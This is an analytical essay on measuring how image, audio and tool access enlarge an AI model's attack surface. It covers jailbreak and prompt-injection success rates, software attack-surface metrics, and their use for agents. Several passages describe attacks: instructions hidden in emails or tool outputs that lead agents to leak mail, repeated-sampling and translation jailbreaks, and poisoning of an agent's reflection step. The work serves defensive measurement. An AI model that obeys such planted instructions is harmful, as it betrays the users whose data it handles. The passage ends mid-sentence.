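# Measuring how added modalities and tools enlarge a model's attack surface

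## What an attack surface is and what a jailbreak rate measures

An attack surface is the set of ways an adversary can enter a system and potentially cause damage. The term comes from software security. Engineers list a program's entry points, where outside data comes in (such as a text box or a file upload), and its exit points, where data or effects go out (such as a displayed answer or a sent email). They then weight each point to compare versions of the program. Early chat models had one entry point, a text box, and one exit point, a text reply. Developers have since added image, sound and video inputs, and have connected models to tools that search the web, run code and send email.

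Suppose a developer wants to add image uploads, or a tool that reads and sends email, to a text-only chat model. The developer can estimate how much more exposed the product will be by counting and weighting the new entry and exit points, as for any other software, or by attacking the old and new versions and comparing how often the attacks work. The two methods can give different answers. Results from the second are also harder to interpret than they look, because the percentage that researchers report, the attack success rate, depends heavily on how they run the test.

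### How three kinds of system take in data

A text-only model takes tokens as input, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. A lookup table converts each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and the model computes its reply from the sequence of vectors. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's message and anything the user pastes into that message all enter the model this way.

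A multimodal model accepts at least one modality, or kind of input, besides text. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for speech, using the open model Qwen2.5-Omni as an example. The software turns the sound wave into frames of acoustic features. An encoder (a separate neural network) and a projector then convert the frames into vectors of the same length as the text vectors. If the text yields *n* vectors and the recording *m*, the language model receives a single sequence of *n* + *m* vectors. Developers typically train the encoder and projector first, with the language model held fixed, so that speech is mapped into a space the model already handles. They then train everything together. Images go through their own encoder into the same kind of shared space.

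Older voice systems use a cascaded pipeline, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text-only model reads it. The transcript leaves out tone of voice and background noise, so the language model never receives them. Two products with the same entry points, such as a microphone button, can therefore differ in how much of the attacker's input reaches the model.

A tool-using model, often called an agent, works in a loop. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes an agent that plans a step, selects a tool, runs it, updates the state, and repeats until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. The update matters most for security because it adds the tool's result, such as a web page or the contents of an inbox, to the context. The model reads this running record, which also holds the user's own words, before its next step. NIST (2025),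 the US standards institute, attributes this weakness to generative models using one channel for both data and instructions.

Developers try to train models to make this distinction. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, puts tools at the bottom of a chain of command, below the platform, the developer and the user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes its rule that, by default, the model must treat instructions inside images, attachments and tool outputs as information. A model can still fail to follow this rule.

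### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that a user, acting as the attacker, writes to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the example of an outsider who hides an instruction in an email, which an agent reads while summarising the user's inbox. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that the outsider need not interact with the agent when the attack takes effect. The victim is often the user, for instance when the agent forwards private mail to the attacker.

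Writers have long confused jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained on his weblog that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still describes the terms as "often conflated". The techniques overlap, as NIST notes, because planted text can use jailbreak methods. They differ in which entry point the attacker controls. A jailbreaker types into the user's channel, while an injector controls only something the model may later read.

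An injection rate is the share of attacks that succeed among those that planted something in the content a model reads. A model that reads no outside content therefore has no injection rate. A rate of 0% would mean that attackers got their text in front of the model and failed every time. Dehghantanha accordingly excludes plain question-answering, without tools or external content, from the survey. The developer with the email tool has no earlier injection rate to subtract. The effect of adding image uploads is easier to measure, since users can attempt jailbreaks both before and after the change.

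Being text-only does not quite guarantee the exemption, though. Users bring in outside content when they paste a stranger's email into the text box or upload a picture found on the web.

Jailbreaks and injections also differ in what counts as success. Someone has to read a jailbroken answer and decide whether it is harmful, while in an injection test the tester can often check whether an action took place. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, gives agents a legitimate task and data that contains a planted task. In its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an attack succeeds if the agent completes the planted task. A 10% jailbreak rate and a 10% injection rate therefore measure different outcomes, and adding them gives no meaningful total.

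### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, that a judge rules successful under a stated attack budget: how many tries, how much computation and what access the attacker gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading, because in jailbreak research the figure usually counts goals and not attacks. The tester takes a list of forbidden requests, tries each one up to *K* times, and marks a request as broken if any reply passes the judge:

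ASR(*K*) = requests with at least one success in *K* tries ÷ all requests

If each try at a request independently has the same chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try. Over 90 tries, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, although no single try is more effective.

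How fast the jailbreak rate rises with repeated tries depends on how the successes are spread across the requests. For example, three hypothetical models could each face 100 requests and have a jailbreak rate of 5% on single tries.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every request | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% on half the requests, none on the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
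| Certain on five requests, none on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A tester who stopped after one try would call the three equally safe. Real systems seem to lie between the extremes. CAISI repeated attacks on five planted tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had independently had a 57% chance of success on every task, the attacks would have succeeded on practically all of them within 25 tries. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In one setting without safeguards, injections worked 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th.

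Some published comparisons of jailbreak methods are misleading because the methods got different numbers of tries. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first method drew 392 replies per request and picked the most promising, while the rival drew only one. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

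Even when two attacks get equal budgets, which one ranks higher can depend on the size of the budget. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared a method in which a second model searches for better attacks with one that retries random variations. On a small Llama model, the search method had the higher success rate after five calls (60.5% to 43.5%), but the random method was ahead after 100 (96.0% to 91.5%). They propose measuring budgets in calls to the target model, because every attack of this kind must make them, testers can count them, and providers limit them, and reporting the attacker's own computation separately.

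Some of the success credited to a clever attack may come from repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to the small open model Llama 2-7B. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With 100 replies per request, at an ordinary randomness setting, half of the requests produced at least one answer that their stricter judge classified as harmful. A test of image input therefore needs a text baseline with the same number of attempts. Otherwise, the tester may attribute to the image an effect of the extra attempts.

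The attack budget should also include the attacker's skill and preparation. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute built attacks for one particular model, the success rate in a simulated workplace rose to 81%, from 11% with the strongest existing attack. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers have developed text jailbreaks much further than audio ones, so a low jailbreak rate for speech could mean only that few people have tried hard to break it.

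A jailbreak rate also depends on the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It scored 96.0% with a judge that looks only for refusal phrases and 2.7% with a language model that also rates how specific and convincing the answer is. When they examined the final replies from one of the three target models, 31 of 50 had translated the request back into English instead of answering it. The first judge counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it gives no help. Which judge is stricter can also depend on the attack. A third judge, a trained classifier, gave the translation attack 62.7%, far more than the language-model judge did, but gave a fictional-scenario attack zero where the language-model judge gave 37.3%.

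The threshold for success is a separate choice. In that study, a reply counted if its combined score exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) counted a reply if it contained any relevant information, even if incomplete, and checked the flagged replies by hand. For some of their tests, He and colleagues accepted only the top mark on a five-point rubric. Because these thresholds differ, the reported percentages measure different events.

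Using one judge throughout helps less than one might hope, because its mistakes may fall unevenly. If the true rate is *a*, the expected reported rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × *a* + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where jailbreaks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The reported success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. These rates would result if the judge counted 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. The same could happen between modalities. If a model sometimes describes a picture of a forbidden request without acting on it, a judge that mistakes description for compliance will inflate the image rate without affecting the text rate.

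The choice of requests affects the jailbreak rate even without an attack. Chu and colleagues assembled 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that models answered between 31% and 52% of them when first asked, without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the list included items such as a request for tips on adult dating apps, which doesn't violate any reasonable reading of a provider's policy. They judged only one of the ten requests on political activities a clear violation. Such a list measures a model's willingness to answer ordinary questions as much as its safety. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites other settings that change the rate, including the system prompt and the template that formats the conversation.

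The jailbreak rate is still more useful than asking only whether an attack exists, since one nearly always does. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models. Participants broke every model at least once, but the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. A rate can show that difference if the tester uses the same requests, budget and judge for every system and checks the judge's errors on each one.

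### Modalities accepted and modalities used

A request may use only some of the modalities a model accepts. For example, a model that accepts text, images and audio may receive a request in text alone. Treating a test of that request as a test of "a multimodal model" in general causes much confusion. Hughes and colleagues got different success rates from the same models depending on whether they attacked through text, images or speech. Their image attacks used two modalities, because a line of text accompanied each image.

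Attackers also differ in which inputs they can reach. Chen and colleagues test one attacker who can use text and audio and another who can use only audio, as with a voice assistant that has no keyboard. The underlying model accepts the same inputs in both cases.

A developer who adds image uploads therefore has two questions to answer. The first is whether a request succeeds more often as an image than as text, which a tester can measure by sending the same requests to the same model and changing only the modality. The second is whether the training that taught the model to accept images also changed how it responds to text. Answering that requires a comparison with the model as it was before that training.

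A lower jailbreak rate for images than for text also doesn't show that image input is harmless. Suppose text attacks break 20 of 100 requests and image attacks break 15. If those 15 are all among the 20, image input doesn't let the attacker break any more requests. If none of them are, an attacker with enough tries to use both methods can break 35. The rates are 20% and 15% in both cases, so the tester has to record which requests each type of attack broke.

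## How attack surface is measured in ordinary software

Michael Howard of Microsoft brought the term "attack surface" into software security in 2003. Software companies were spending more on security but could not easily tell whether it made their products safer. Howard counted the opportunities that a running system gives an attacker, whether or not anyone knows of a bug behind them. Counting known bugs misses undiscovered ones and gives trivial and disastrous bugs the same weight, while counting security bulletins does not account for how a particular machine is set up.

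### Howard's quotient for Windows

Howard began with 17 "attack vectors", features of Windows that attackers had often used, such as open network sockets, services that run with administrator rights, and enabled guest accounts. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) raised the total to 20 by adding three for browsers and mail programs that run scripts or similar embedded code.

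The Relative Attack Surface Quotient is the sum of the weights given to each instance of an attack vector. An open socket counts for 1.0. A named pipe, which programs use to exchange data, counts for 0.8 because outsiders generally cannot reach it over the internet. An installed service counts for 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. A service with both features adds 2.1 to the total, slightly more than two open sockets do.

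Howard and his co-authors compared the attack surfaces of Windows NT 4.0, Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003. Turning on IIS, Microsoft's web server, raised NT 4.0's score sharply but Server 2003's only slightly. Windows 2000, which came with IIS on, scored 342.2, against 598.3 for NT 4.0 with IIS. Applying Microsoft's security checklists, which tell administrators to disable services, remove unnecessary accounts and tighten permissions, lowered the scores to 305.1 for Windows 2000 and 395.4 for NT 4.0.

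These results agreed with what users had seen. The Code Red and Nimda worms were a far greater danger to NT 4.0 machines with IIS than to those without it, and many of the affected Windows 2000 users did not know they were running a web server. This agreement is only weak support for the scores, because Howard had chosen the vectors from past attacks on Windows, so the scores would be expected to fit such attacks. The fit is also imperfect. Howard and colleagues report that locked-down machines escaped Code Red, yet a locked-down NT 4.0 machine scored worse (395.4) than a default Windows 2000 machine (342.2), a configuration the worms did affect.

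The three authors themselves advise against reading much into the total. Adding sockets to user accounts mixes different units, and the sum can hide large differences. If two vectors have equal weights, a system with ten instances of the first and none of the second gets the same total as a system with the reverse. The sum also ignores how the parts interact. A socket opened by an administrator-level service counts the same as one opened by an ordinary service, although the first is more dangerous. The authors prefer specific comparisons, such as that one system has fewer services running by default, to comparisons of total scores.

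They also say that the systems being compared should be closely related, such as two versions of the same product, and face the same threats. Using scores to rank Windows against Linux would be "a big mistake", because both the relevant vectors and the threats differ. A score also describes only one configuration, and an owner who turns features on over time can lose the benefit of a cautious default.

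### The Linux trial

Manadhata and Wing (2004), in *Measuring a System's Attack Surface*, tried the approach on four Linux installations. Because listing everything in Linux that an attacker might touch was impractical, they went through a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and sorted the affected parts of the system into 14 classes. They could count only 11 of the 14, and gave none of them a numerical weight.

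Without weights, the researchers could only compare the systems class by class. Red Hat had more instances than Debian in five classes, fewer in one and the same number in five. They concluded that Red Hat was more exposed, which matched Debian's reputation as the more secure system. But Debian had three more open sockets, while Red Hat had five more services running as root, the account with full control of the machine. Someone who thought sockets mattered much more than services could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same counts.

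The counts also leave out how well a service protects itself. Manadhata and Wing counted 40 open sockets on their university's customised version of Red Hat, compared with 12 on the standard version. The university had replaced several standard services with versions that used stronger authentication, and they acknowledged that their measurement did not account for this.

Both trials relied on experts who knew the system and its history of attacks. In *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) described the earlier methods as ad hoc and Howard's as hard to replicate. A list based on past attacks is also of little use for a new kind of product with no attack history. They therefore looked for a method that would identify the relevant parts of a system from how data moves through it.

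### Entry points, channels and stored data

In the new method, the entry points are the individual functions in a program's code that receive data from outside. A function is a direct entry point in any of three cases:

- a user or another program calls it and passes it data;
- it reads stored data, such as a configuration file;
- it calls another program and receives a result, much as an AI model receives a tool's reply.

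An indirect entry point gets outside data from another function in the same program. For example, a web server's login function may pass a password to a function in the authentication module. The second function takes no input directly from outside the program, but an attacker's input still reaches it. The definition is recursive, so it covers data that passes through any number of functions. Direct and indirect exit points are defined the same way for data leaving the program.

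The attack surface has two more components. Channels are the connections through which an attacker reaches the functions, such as network sockets. Untrusted data items are files, cookies, database records and other lasting data that both the program and the attacker can use. An attacker can write to a file that the program reads later. The surface is then a triple

⟨*M*, *C*, *I*⟩

where *M* is the set of entry and exit points, *C* the set of channels and *I* the set of untrusted data items.

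Counting the members of each set would treat them all as equally dangerous, so Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, weight each one by its damage-effort ratio, the harm it allows divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. The harm a function allows depends on the privilege it runs with, since an attacker who takes over the function gains that privilege. For a channel, the harm depends on the protocol, and for a data item, on the type. For instance, a file can contain executable code, but an entry in the Windows registry cannot. In all three cases, the effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first acquire.

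The analyst ranks the levels of privilege and access and then gives them numbers. If an attacker could do three times as much damage with one privilege as with another, its number should be three times as high. Adding the ratios within each set gives the measurement:

⟨total for *M*, total for *C*, total for *I*⟩

Keeping the three totals separate avoids adding functions to sockets and files. It also means one system can be better than another on one total and worse on a different one.

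Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing also proved that a larger attack surface gives the same attacker a larger number of potential attacks. In the theorem, "larger" means that one system has every entry point, exit point, channel and untrusted data item that the other has, and at least one more. The two systems must otherwise be equal and run in the same environment. A potential attack is any sequence of steps in which data enters or leaves the system. Every sequence possible against the smaller system is still possible against the larger one, so the addition can only increase the number of potential attacks.

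This covers nested configurations, such as the same program with a feature switched on and off. It does not rank two systems that each have an entry point the other lacks. It also does not imply that the extra attacks would work, since any exchange of data with the system counts as a potential attack. Adding a feature often changes other code too, and then the systems are not otherwise equal.

### Two mail servers compared

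Manadhata, Tan and their co-authors applied the method to two IMAP servers, Courier and Cyrus, which store email and let users' mail applications read it. The servers were similar in size, at about 33,000 and 34,000 lines of code respectively.

To find the direct entry and exit points, they searched for functions that call C's standard input and output routines. They marked where in the code the program changes its privilege and where it checks a user's login. A function that can run at several levels of privilege or access counts once for each combination. They found the channels and files by watching default installations run. Their totals are underestimates because they had no tool that could trace every indirect point, so they included only some of the indirect entry points and none of the indirect exit points.

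The researchers gave root a privilege value of 5, the special account Cyrus runs under a 4, and an ordinary logged-in user a 3. They gave an administrator's login an access value of 4, an ordinary login a 3, and anonymous access or no login a 1.

| Server | Privilege of the function | Access the attacker needs | Entry and exit points | Damage-effort ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
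| Courier | Root | No login | 56 | 5 ÷ 1 | 280.0 |
| Courier | Root | Ordinary login | 31 | 5 ÷ 3 | 51.7 |
| Courier | Ordinary user | Ordinary login | 142 | 3 ÷ 3 | 142.0 |
| Cyrus | Special account | No login | 40 | 4 ÷ 1 | 160.0 |
| Cyrus | Special account | Anonymous access | 35 | 4 ÷ 1 | 140.0 |
| Cyrus | Special account | Ordinary login | 35 | 4 ÷ 3 | 46.7 |
| Cyrus | Special account | Administrator's login | 37 | 4 ÷ 4 | 37.0 |

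The contributions add up to about 474 for Courier and 384 for Cyrus. The published total for Cyrus, 383.60, matches apart from rounding. The published total for Courier, 522.00, does not match, so there must be an error in either that total or the published counts and weights. Courier has the higher total either way. More than half of its total comes from the 56 points that run as root and need no login, although these are only a quarter of its points.

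The order reverses for channels, where Cyrus scores higher than Courier. Courier has two network sockets that anyone can try to reach, which count as 1 each, and a local socket that requires a login, which counts as 0.25, for a total of 2.25. Cyrus has one more network socket, which lets users edit their mail filters, for a total of 3.25. For data items, Courier scores 72.13 and Cyrus scores 66.50.

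Manadhata and colleagues therefore suggest Cyrus to an administrator who worries about attackers gaining privileges on the machine or about the safety of the email files, and Courier to one who worries about the number of open channels. Choosing between the two requires a judgement about which danger is greater, which the method does not provide.

### How much the weights matter

The values are also a matter of judgement, so they tested how much different values would change the ranking. They used the mail servers and two file transfer programs, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, which have 107 and 109 entry and exit points. They kept the order of the privilege and access levels fixed and varied the gap between consecutive levels from 1 to 20.

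ProFTPD had the smaller total for its functions, 349.7 against 444.6, when the gap was 2 for privilege and 17 for access. Changing the gaps to 17 and 6 gave it the larger total, 1,785.3 against 1,672.1, although neither program had changed. The ranking of the mail servers was much more stable. Courier has so many more entry and exit points than Cyrus that its total for functions was higher under almost every choice of gaps. No choice could change the order for channels, because Cyrus has every kind of channel that Courier has, plus one extra socket.

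The ranking is therefore most trustworthy when one system contains the other or has far more entry points. When the counts are close, the result can depend on the analyst's weights. Manadhata and colleagues recommend medium gaps between privilege levels so that privilege and access both influence the total. This is sensible, but it does not show that medium gaps reflect what attackers do.

### The designers' own evidence

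An attack surface measurement describes a program's exposure, not the quality of its code. Manadhata and his co-authors stress in both of their 2007 reports that a large measurement does not imply many vulnerabilities. They claim that attackers will probably need less effort to exploit whatever vulnerabilities a more exposed system has, and will do more damage when they succeed. Since most code contains some vulnerabilities, they consider it prudent to choose the system with the smaller surface.

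The Sasser worm exploited a bug in a Windows interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The worm did not affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had reduced the exposure by restricting the interface to local administrators, which it could do without knowing about the bug.

To test the assumptions behind the method, the 2007 team first surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators by email. Most agreed that functions (95%), channels (95%) and data (85%) were the right things to measure. Seventy percent agreed that the damage-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, while 20% disagreed. Only 45% thought that a channel's protocol or a data item's type indicates the potential damage. Those who disagreed argued that the damage depends on the function that processes the data, and the team accepted that it might be better to give all channels and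 data items the same damage value. The survey shows that the assumptions seem plausible to practitioners, but it doesn't show that they predict attacks.

The team then collected 202 observations from 110 Microsoft security bulletins published between January 2004 and February 2006. All of them involved functions, 170 involved channels and 108 involved data items. The team took this as confirmation that these are the resources attackers use. But a security bulletin describes a flaw in code, so it will nearly always involve a function. The sample also contains no resources that attackers ignored, so it can't show that the method separates likely targets from unlikely ones.

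In a more informative statistical analysis of the same bulletins, the team tested whether the privilege and access levels could explain Microsoft's severity rating for each vulnerability, on a four-step scale from low to critical. Higher privilege was associated with higher severity (a coefficient of 0.948), and stricter access requirements with lower severity (−0.584). Both results were statistically significant. Stricter access requirements for channels and data items were also associated with lower severity. However, Microsoft bases its ratings on the impact of a vulnerability and the difficulty of exploiting it, which are close to the damage and effort in the ratio. The analysis shows that the method is consistent with Microsoft's expert judgments about what makes a flaw serious, but it did not consider how often attackers exploited the flaws.

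The team did not check its actual measurements, such as the ranking of the two file-transfer programs, against real attacks, but left that for future work.

### Later tests of prediction

Researchers have since found fairly good evidence that exposed parts of a program contain more of its known vulnerabilities. A buyer or developer would want to know whether a program with a larger total attack surface suffers more successful attacks than a similar program with a smaller one, but there is much less evidence on that.

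In *Beyond the Attack Surface* (2016), Munaiah and Meneely criticise earlier measures for covering only the perimeter of the software. They compare software to a castle, where an inner courtyard can be especially risky because several routes in meet there. They mapped the calls between functions in two large open-source programs, the video converter FFmpeg and the network analyser Wireshark. For each function and source file, they calculated the average distance to entry points, to exit points and to functions that make dangerous system calls. They also simulated an attacker who moves randomly from function to function, repeatedly restarting at the surface, and estimated how often the attacker would reach each function.

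Both kinds of measure had a statistically significant association, ranging from small to large, with the functions and files in which developers had later fixed vulnerabilities. Adding the measures to a model based on the amount of code and the connections between its parts improved predictions by 36% for FFmpeg and 27% for Wireshark, on a score that penalises missed vulnerabilities more than false alarms. This suggests that exposure matters beyond the tendency of larger pieces of code to have more bugs. But the simulated attacker was tuned on the same two programs, so the gains could be smaller elsewhere.

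Theisen, Herzig and colleagues (2015), in *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, used crash records to identify exposed code in Windows 8, instead of counting entry points. When a program crashes, the system can record which functions were running. They reasoned that if a user's actions led to the crash, an attacker could also reach that code. They collected crash records from customers' machines and from Microsoft's security testers, who deliberately feed programs malformed data. The binaries (compiled program files) that appeared in those records made up 48.4% of all binaries and contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. On average, a binary in this group had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as one outside it.

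That contrast probably overstates the effect of exposure. Security testers look for vulnerabilities partly by making programs crash, so some of the same testing may have produced both the crash records and the list of vulnerabilities. Larger binaries are also more likely both to crash and to contain a flaw.

The crash records were much less helpful for pinpointing the vulnerable code. When the researchers limited an existing prediction model to the exposed code, the share of vulnerable binaries it caught rose only from 7% to 10%, and the share of vulnerable source files from 2% to 5%. Half of the binaries it flagged were vulnerable, the same as before.

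In a follow-up, *Risk-based attack surface approximation* (2017), members of the same group applied the technique to the Firefox browser. The 15.8% of files that appeared in crash records contained 73.6% of the vulnerabilities, so the pattern holds for more than one product and company. However, like the test on FFmpeg and Wireshark, these studies compare parts of one program with each other. They do not test the Manadhata and Wing totals, and a method that finds the vulnerable parts of a program may fail to rank two programs correctly.

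Findings are also hard to combine because researchers use "attack surface" to mean different things. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that used the term and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The rest included 48 definitions, and those that other works had cited fell into six groups. Some describe the routes by which data moves through a system, as in the mail-server comparison, and others list features, such as open ports. Others cover only the vulnerabilities that a user can reach, so a program without vulnerabilities would have no attack surface. That contradicts the most frequently cited source for a definition, *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011), whose method depends on distinguishing exposure from vulnerability.

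NIST's glossary defines an attack surface as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Agreeing on a definition would not by itself produce more tests, though. More than half of the works in a 2018 review used the term only theoretically, and just 41 applied it to particular binaries, files or functions.

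## The case for counting the entry points of AI systems

A developer deciding whether to give a chat model image uploads or an email tool usually has a design but no attack data. An attack test requires a working system, a set of attacks and a judge, but the developer can count entry points from the design alone, while it is still easy to change.

### What a list of entry points is good for

A list of entry points drawn from a system's design can include ones that a list of past attacks would miss because nobody has attacked them yet. For example, some agents criticise their own drafts before answering, a step called reflection. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) sorted 74 papers on attacks and found no attacks that entered through this step. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) went through an agent's components one by one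 and listed reflection as an entry point, because an attacker who can plant a false criticism might push the agent into dropping its safety constraints.

Wibowo and Polyzos hold that every new capability directly enlarges the attack surface. Counting the entry and exit points a capability adds is a way to measure that growth. For example, an email tool adds an entry point for the messages it reads and an exit point for those it sends.

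Counting also encourages developers to remove anything a task doesn't need. An agent summarising an email doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete messages. Iyer and Babu point out in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) that leaving those tools available while the agent reads a stranger's message makes safety depend on the model refusing malicious instructions. Removing them prevents their misuse however the attacker phrases the instruction, much as restricting one interface kept the Sasser worm out of Windows Server 2003. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving agents only the tools for the current task, and having each tool declare its scope, inputs, outputs, side effects and risk level. Those declarations would supply much of the information needed for a weighted count.

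Even someone who trusts only attack tests needs a list of entry points to know where to test. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares instructions planted in a tool's output with instructions planted in its description, the text the model reads to learn what the tool does. Defences such as repeating the user's request greatly reduced attacks through outputs but left descriptions much more exposed. A tester who had listed "tools" as a single entry point could have missed this difference. Dehghantanha suggests running the same number of trials, such as 100, on each kind of entry point and holding back any update that raises the rate of unsafe actions by more than two percentage points on any of them.

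### Translating the software method

The parts of the software method correspond roughly to these parts of an AI system:

| In ordinary software | In an AI system | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Function that receives outside data | Step that puts outside data into the model's context | Text box, image upload, tool's reply |
| Function that sends data out | Reply or tool call | Displayed answer, sent email, deleted file |
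| Channel | Connection that an attacker can use to deliver data | Public chat page, phone line, email account |
| Untrusted data item | Stored content that both the attacker and the system can use | Saved memories, document index, shared files |
| Privilege | What the available tools can do with their credentials | Read a calendar, transfer money |
| Effort | Access the attacker needs, and the work of getting the model to comply | Typing a message, altering a tool's reply |

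Privilege is the hardest part to apply to AI systems. Each function in the mail servers ran with a known privilege, but a language model reads all its inputs in one context and can then call any tool it has. An attacker can do little with an image upload in a plain chat model, but the same upload in an agent that can transfer money may let the attacker reach that money. The damage value of an entry point therefore depends on the system's tools, and a new tool should raise the weights of existing entry points as well as adding its own. A simple sum with fixed weights omits this effect, which is one reason some researchers prefer to trace paths from untrusted sources to harmful actions.

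The software method estimates effort from the access rights an attacker needs. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines three levels of access for agents. An attacker at the lowest level can write a user's request or change something the agent will see, such as a product description. The next level covers the agent's memory and the results of its internal tools, and the highest covers its system prompt.

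The effort an attack takes also depends on how easy an entry point is to exploit once the attacker has reached it. Zheng and colleagues tested seven agents on 750 tasks in food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. Several agents failed more than 80% of the time when the attacker controlled tool results or the system prompt. Text planted in the surroundings of the in-store tasks succeeded much less often, in 16% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14% against Gemini 3 Flash. The places that were hardest to reach were among the easiest to exploit. An effort value based only on access would miss this difference, which can change whenever the developer retrains the model.

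The analyst also has to decide what counts as one entry point. A compiled program is already divided into functions, but an AI system has no such natural unit. A connection to an email account could be one tool or a dozen, and the model reads both the description and the reply of each tool. If every item adds to the total, splitting one tool into ten raises the score without giving the attacker anything new. Two systems are comparable only if the analyst counts both by the same rule.

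### A worked example

Suppose an analyst assigns these weights, which are purely illustrative:

| Entry point | Damage | Effort | Damage-effort ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text box | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Image upload | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Audio upload | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Web fetch (the model reads web pages) | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The analyst might give images and audio an effort value of 2 because the attacker has to prepare a file. Web fetch gets a damage value of 3 because a planted instruction can harm a user who has done nothing wrong.

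A model that accepts text, images and audio scores 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. A model with a text box and web fetch scores 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5, so it appears more exposed. But preparing a suitable picture or recording may take no more work than typing. If the analyst lowers the effort value for images and audio to 1, the multimodal model scores 3.0 and the ranking reverses, as it did for the two file transfer programs.

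If images and audio each have the weight *w*, the multimodal model scores 1 + 2*w*, which exceeds 2.5 when *w* is above 0.75. With a damage value of 1, this happens when the effort is below about 1.33. An analyst who knows only that the effort is between 1 and 2 therefore cannot rank the two systems.

Nested configurations avoid this problem because each adds entry points to the one before. Any positive weights give them the same order, provided that the weights stay fixed as the system grows, whereas the order of other configurations depends on the weights the analyst chose. With the original weights, text alone scores 1.0, text and images 1.5, text, images and audio 2.0, and all four entry points 3.5. This order would be the same even if image uploads were practically harmless, so it is not evidence that they are dangerous.

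A defender of counting can reasonably reply that the analyst should try a range of weights and report only the rankings that hold across that range, as Manadhata and his co-authors did for their mail servers. A text-only chat model will probably rank below an agent with twenty tools under any sensible weights. Developers are more likely to need help with closer comparisons, such as images and audio versus web access.

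### Lists of surfaces and tallies of papers

Published lists of an agent's attack surfaces do not yet use consistent units. Dehghantanha's diagram of an agent has ten numbered surfaces. The text describes them under seven headings: prompts, retrieved documents, tools, cloud services, memory, other agents and the supply chain. A summary table has eight rows because it separates indexing documents from retrieving them. These differences hardly matter for a checklist, but a total would depend on which version the analyst used.

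Dehghantanha also proposes eight metrics, none of which adds up the surfaces. Most of them require a running agent. The unsafe action rate, for instance, is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy, and the time to contain is how long an incident lasts before someone or something stops it. The closest to a weighted count is the retrieval risk score, for the documents an agent has just retrieved:

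risk score = Σ (share of the model's reliance on a document) × (risk rating of that document)

Since the shares add up to 1, this measure is an average, so retrieving twenty documents instead of two doesn't raise it unless the extra ones are riskier. An attack surface total, by contrast, rises with every addition. The number of steps between an untrusted input and a privileged action can be calculated from the design alone, but it doesn't reflect how many entry points there are.

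Shahriar and colleagues counted how many of 74 papers covered attacks through each entry point. The conversation, meaning the user's message or the system prompt, was an entry point in 42 papers (56.8%). T
ool outputs were an entry point in 24, the agent's surroundings (such as a web page or screen) in 20, retrieved documents in 17, and messages between agents in five. A paper could be counted under more than one entry point.

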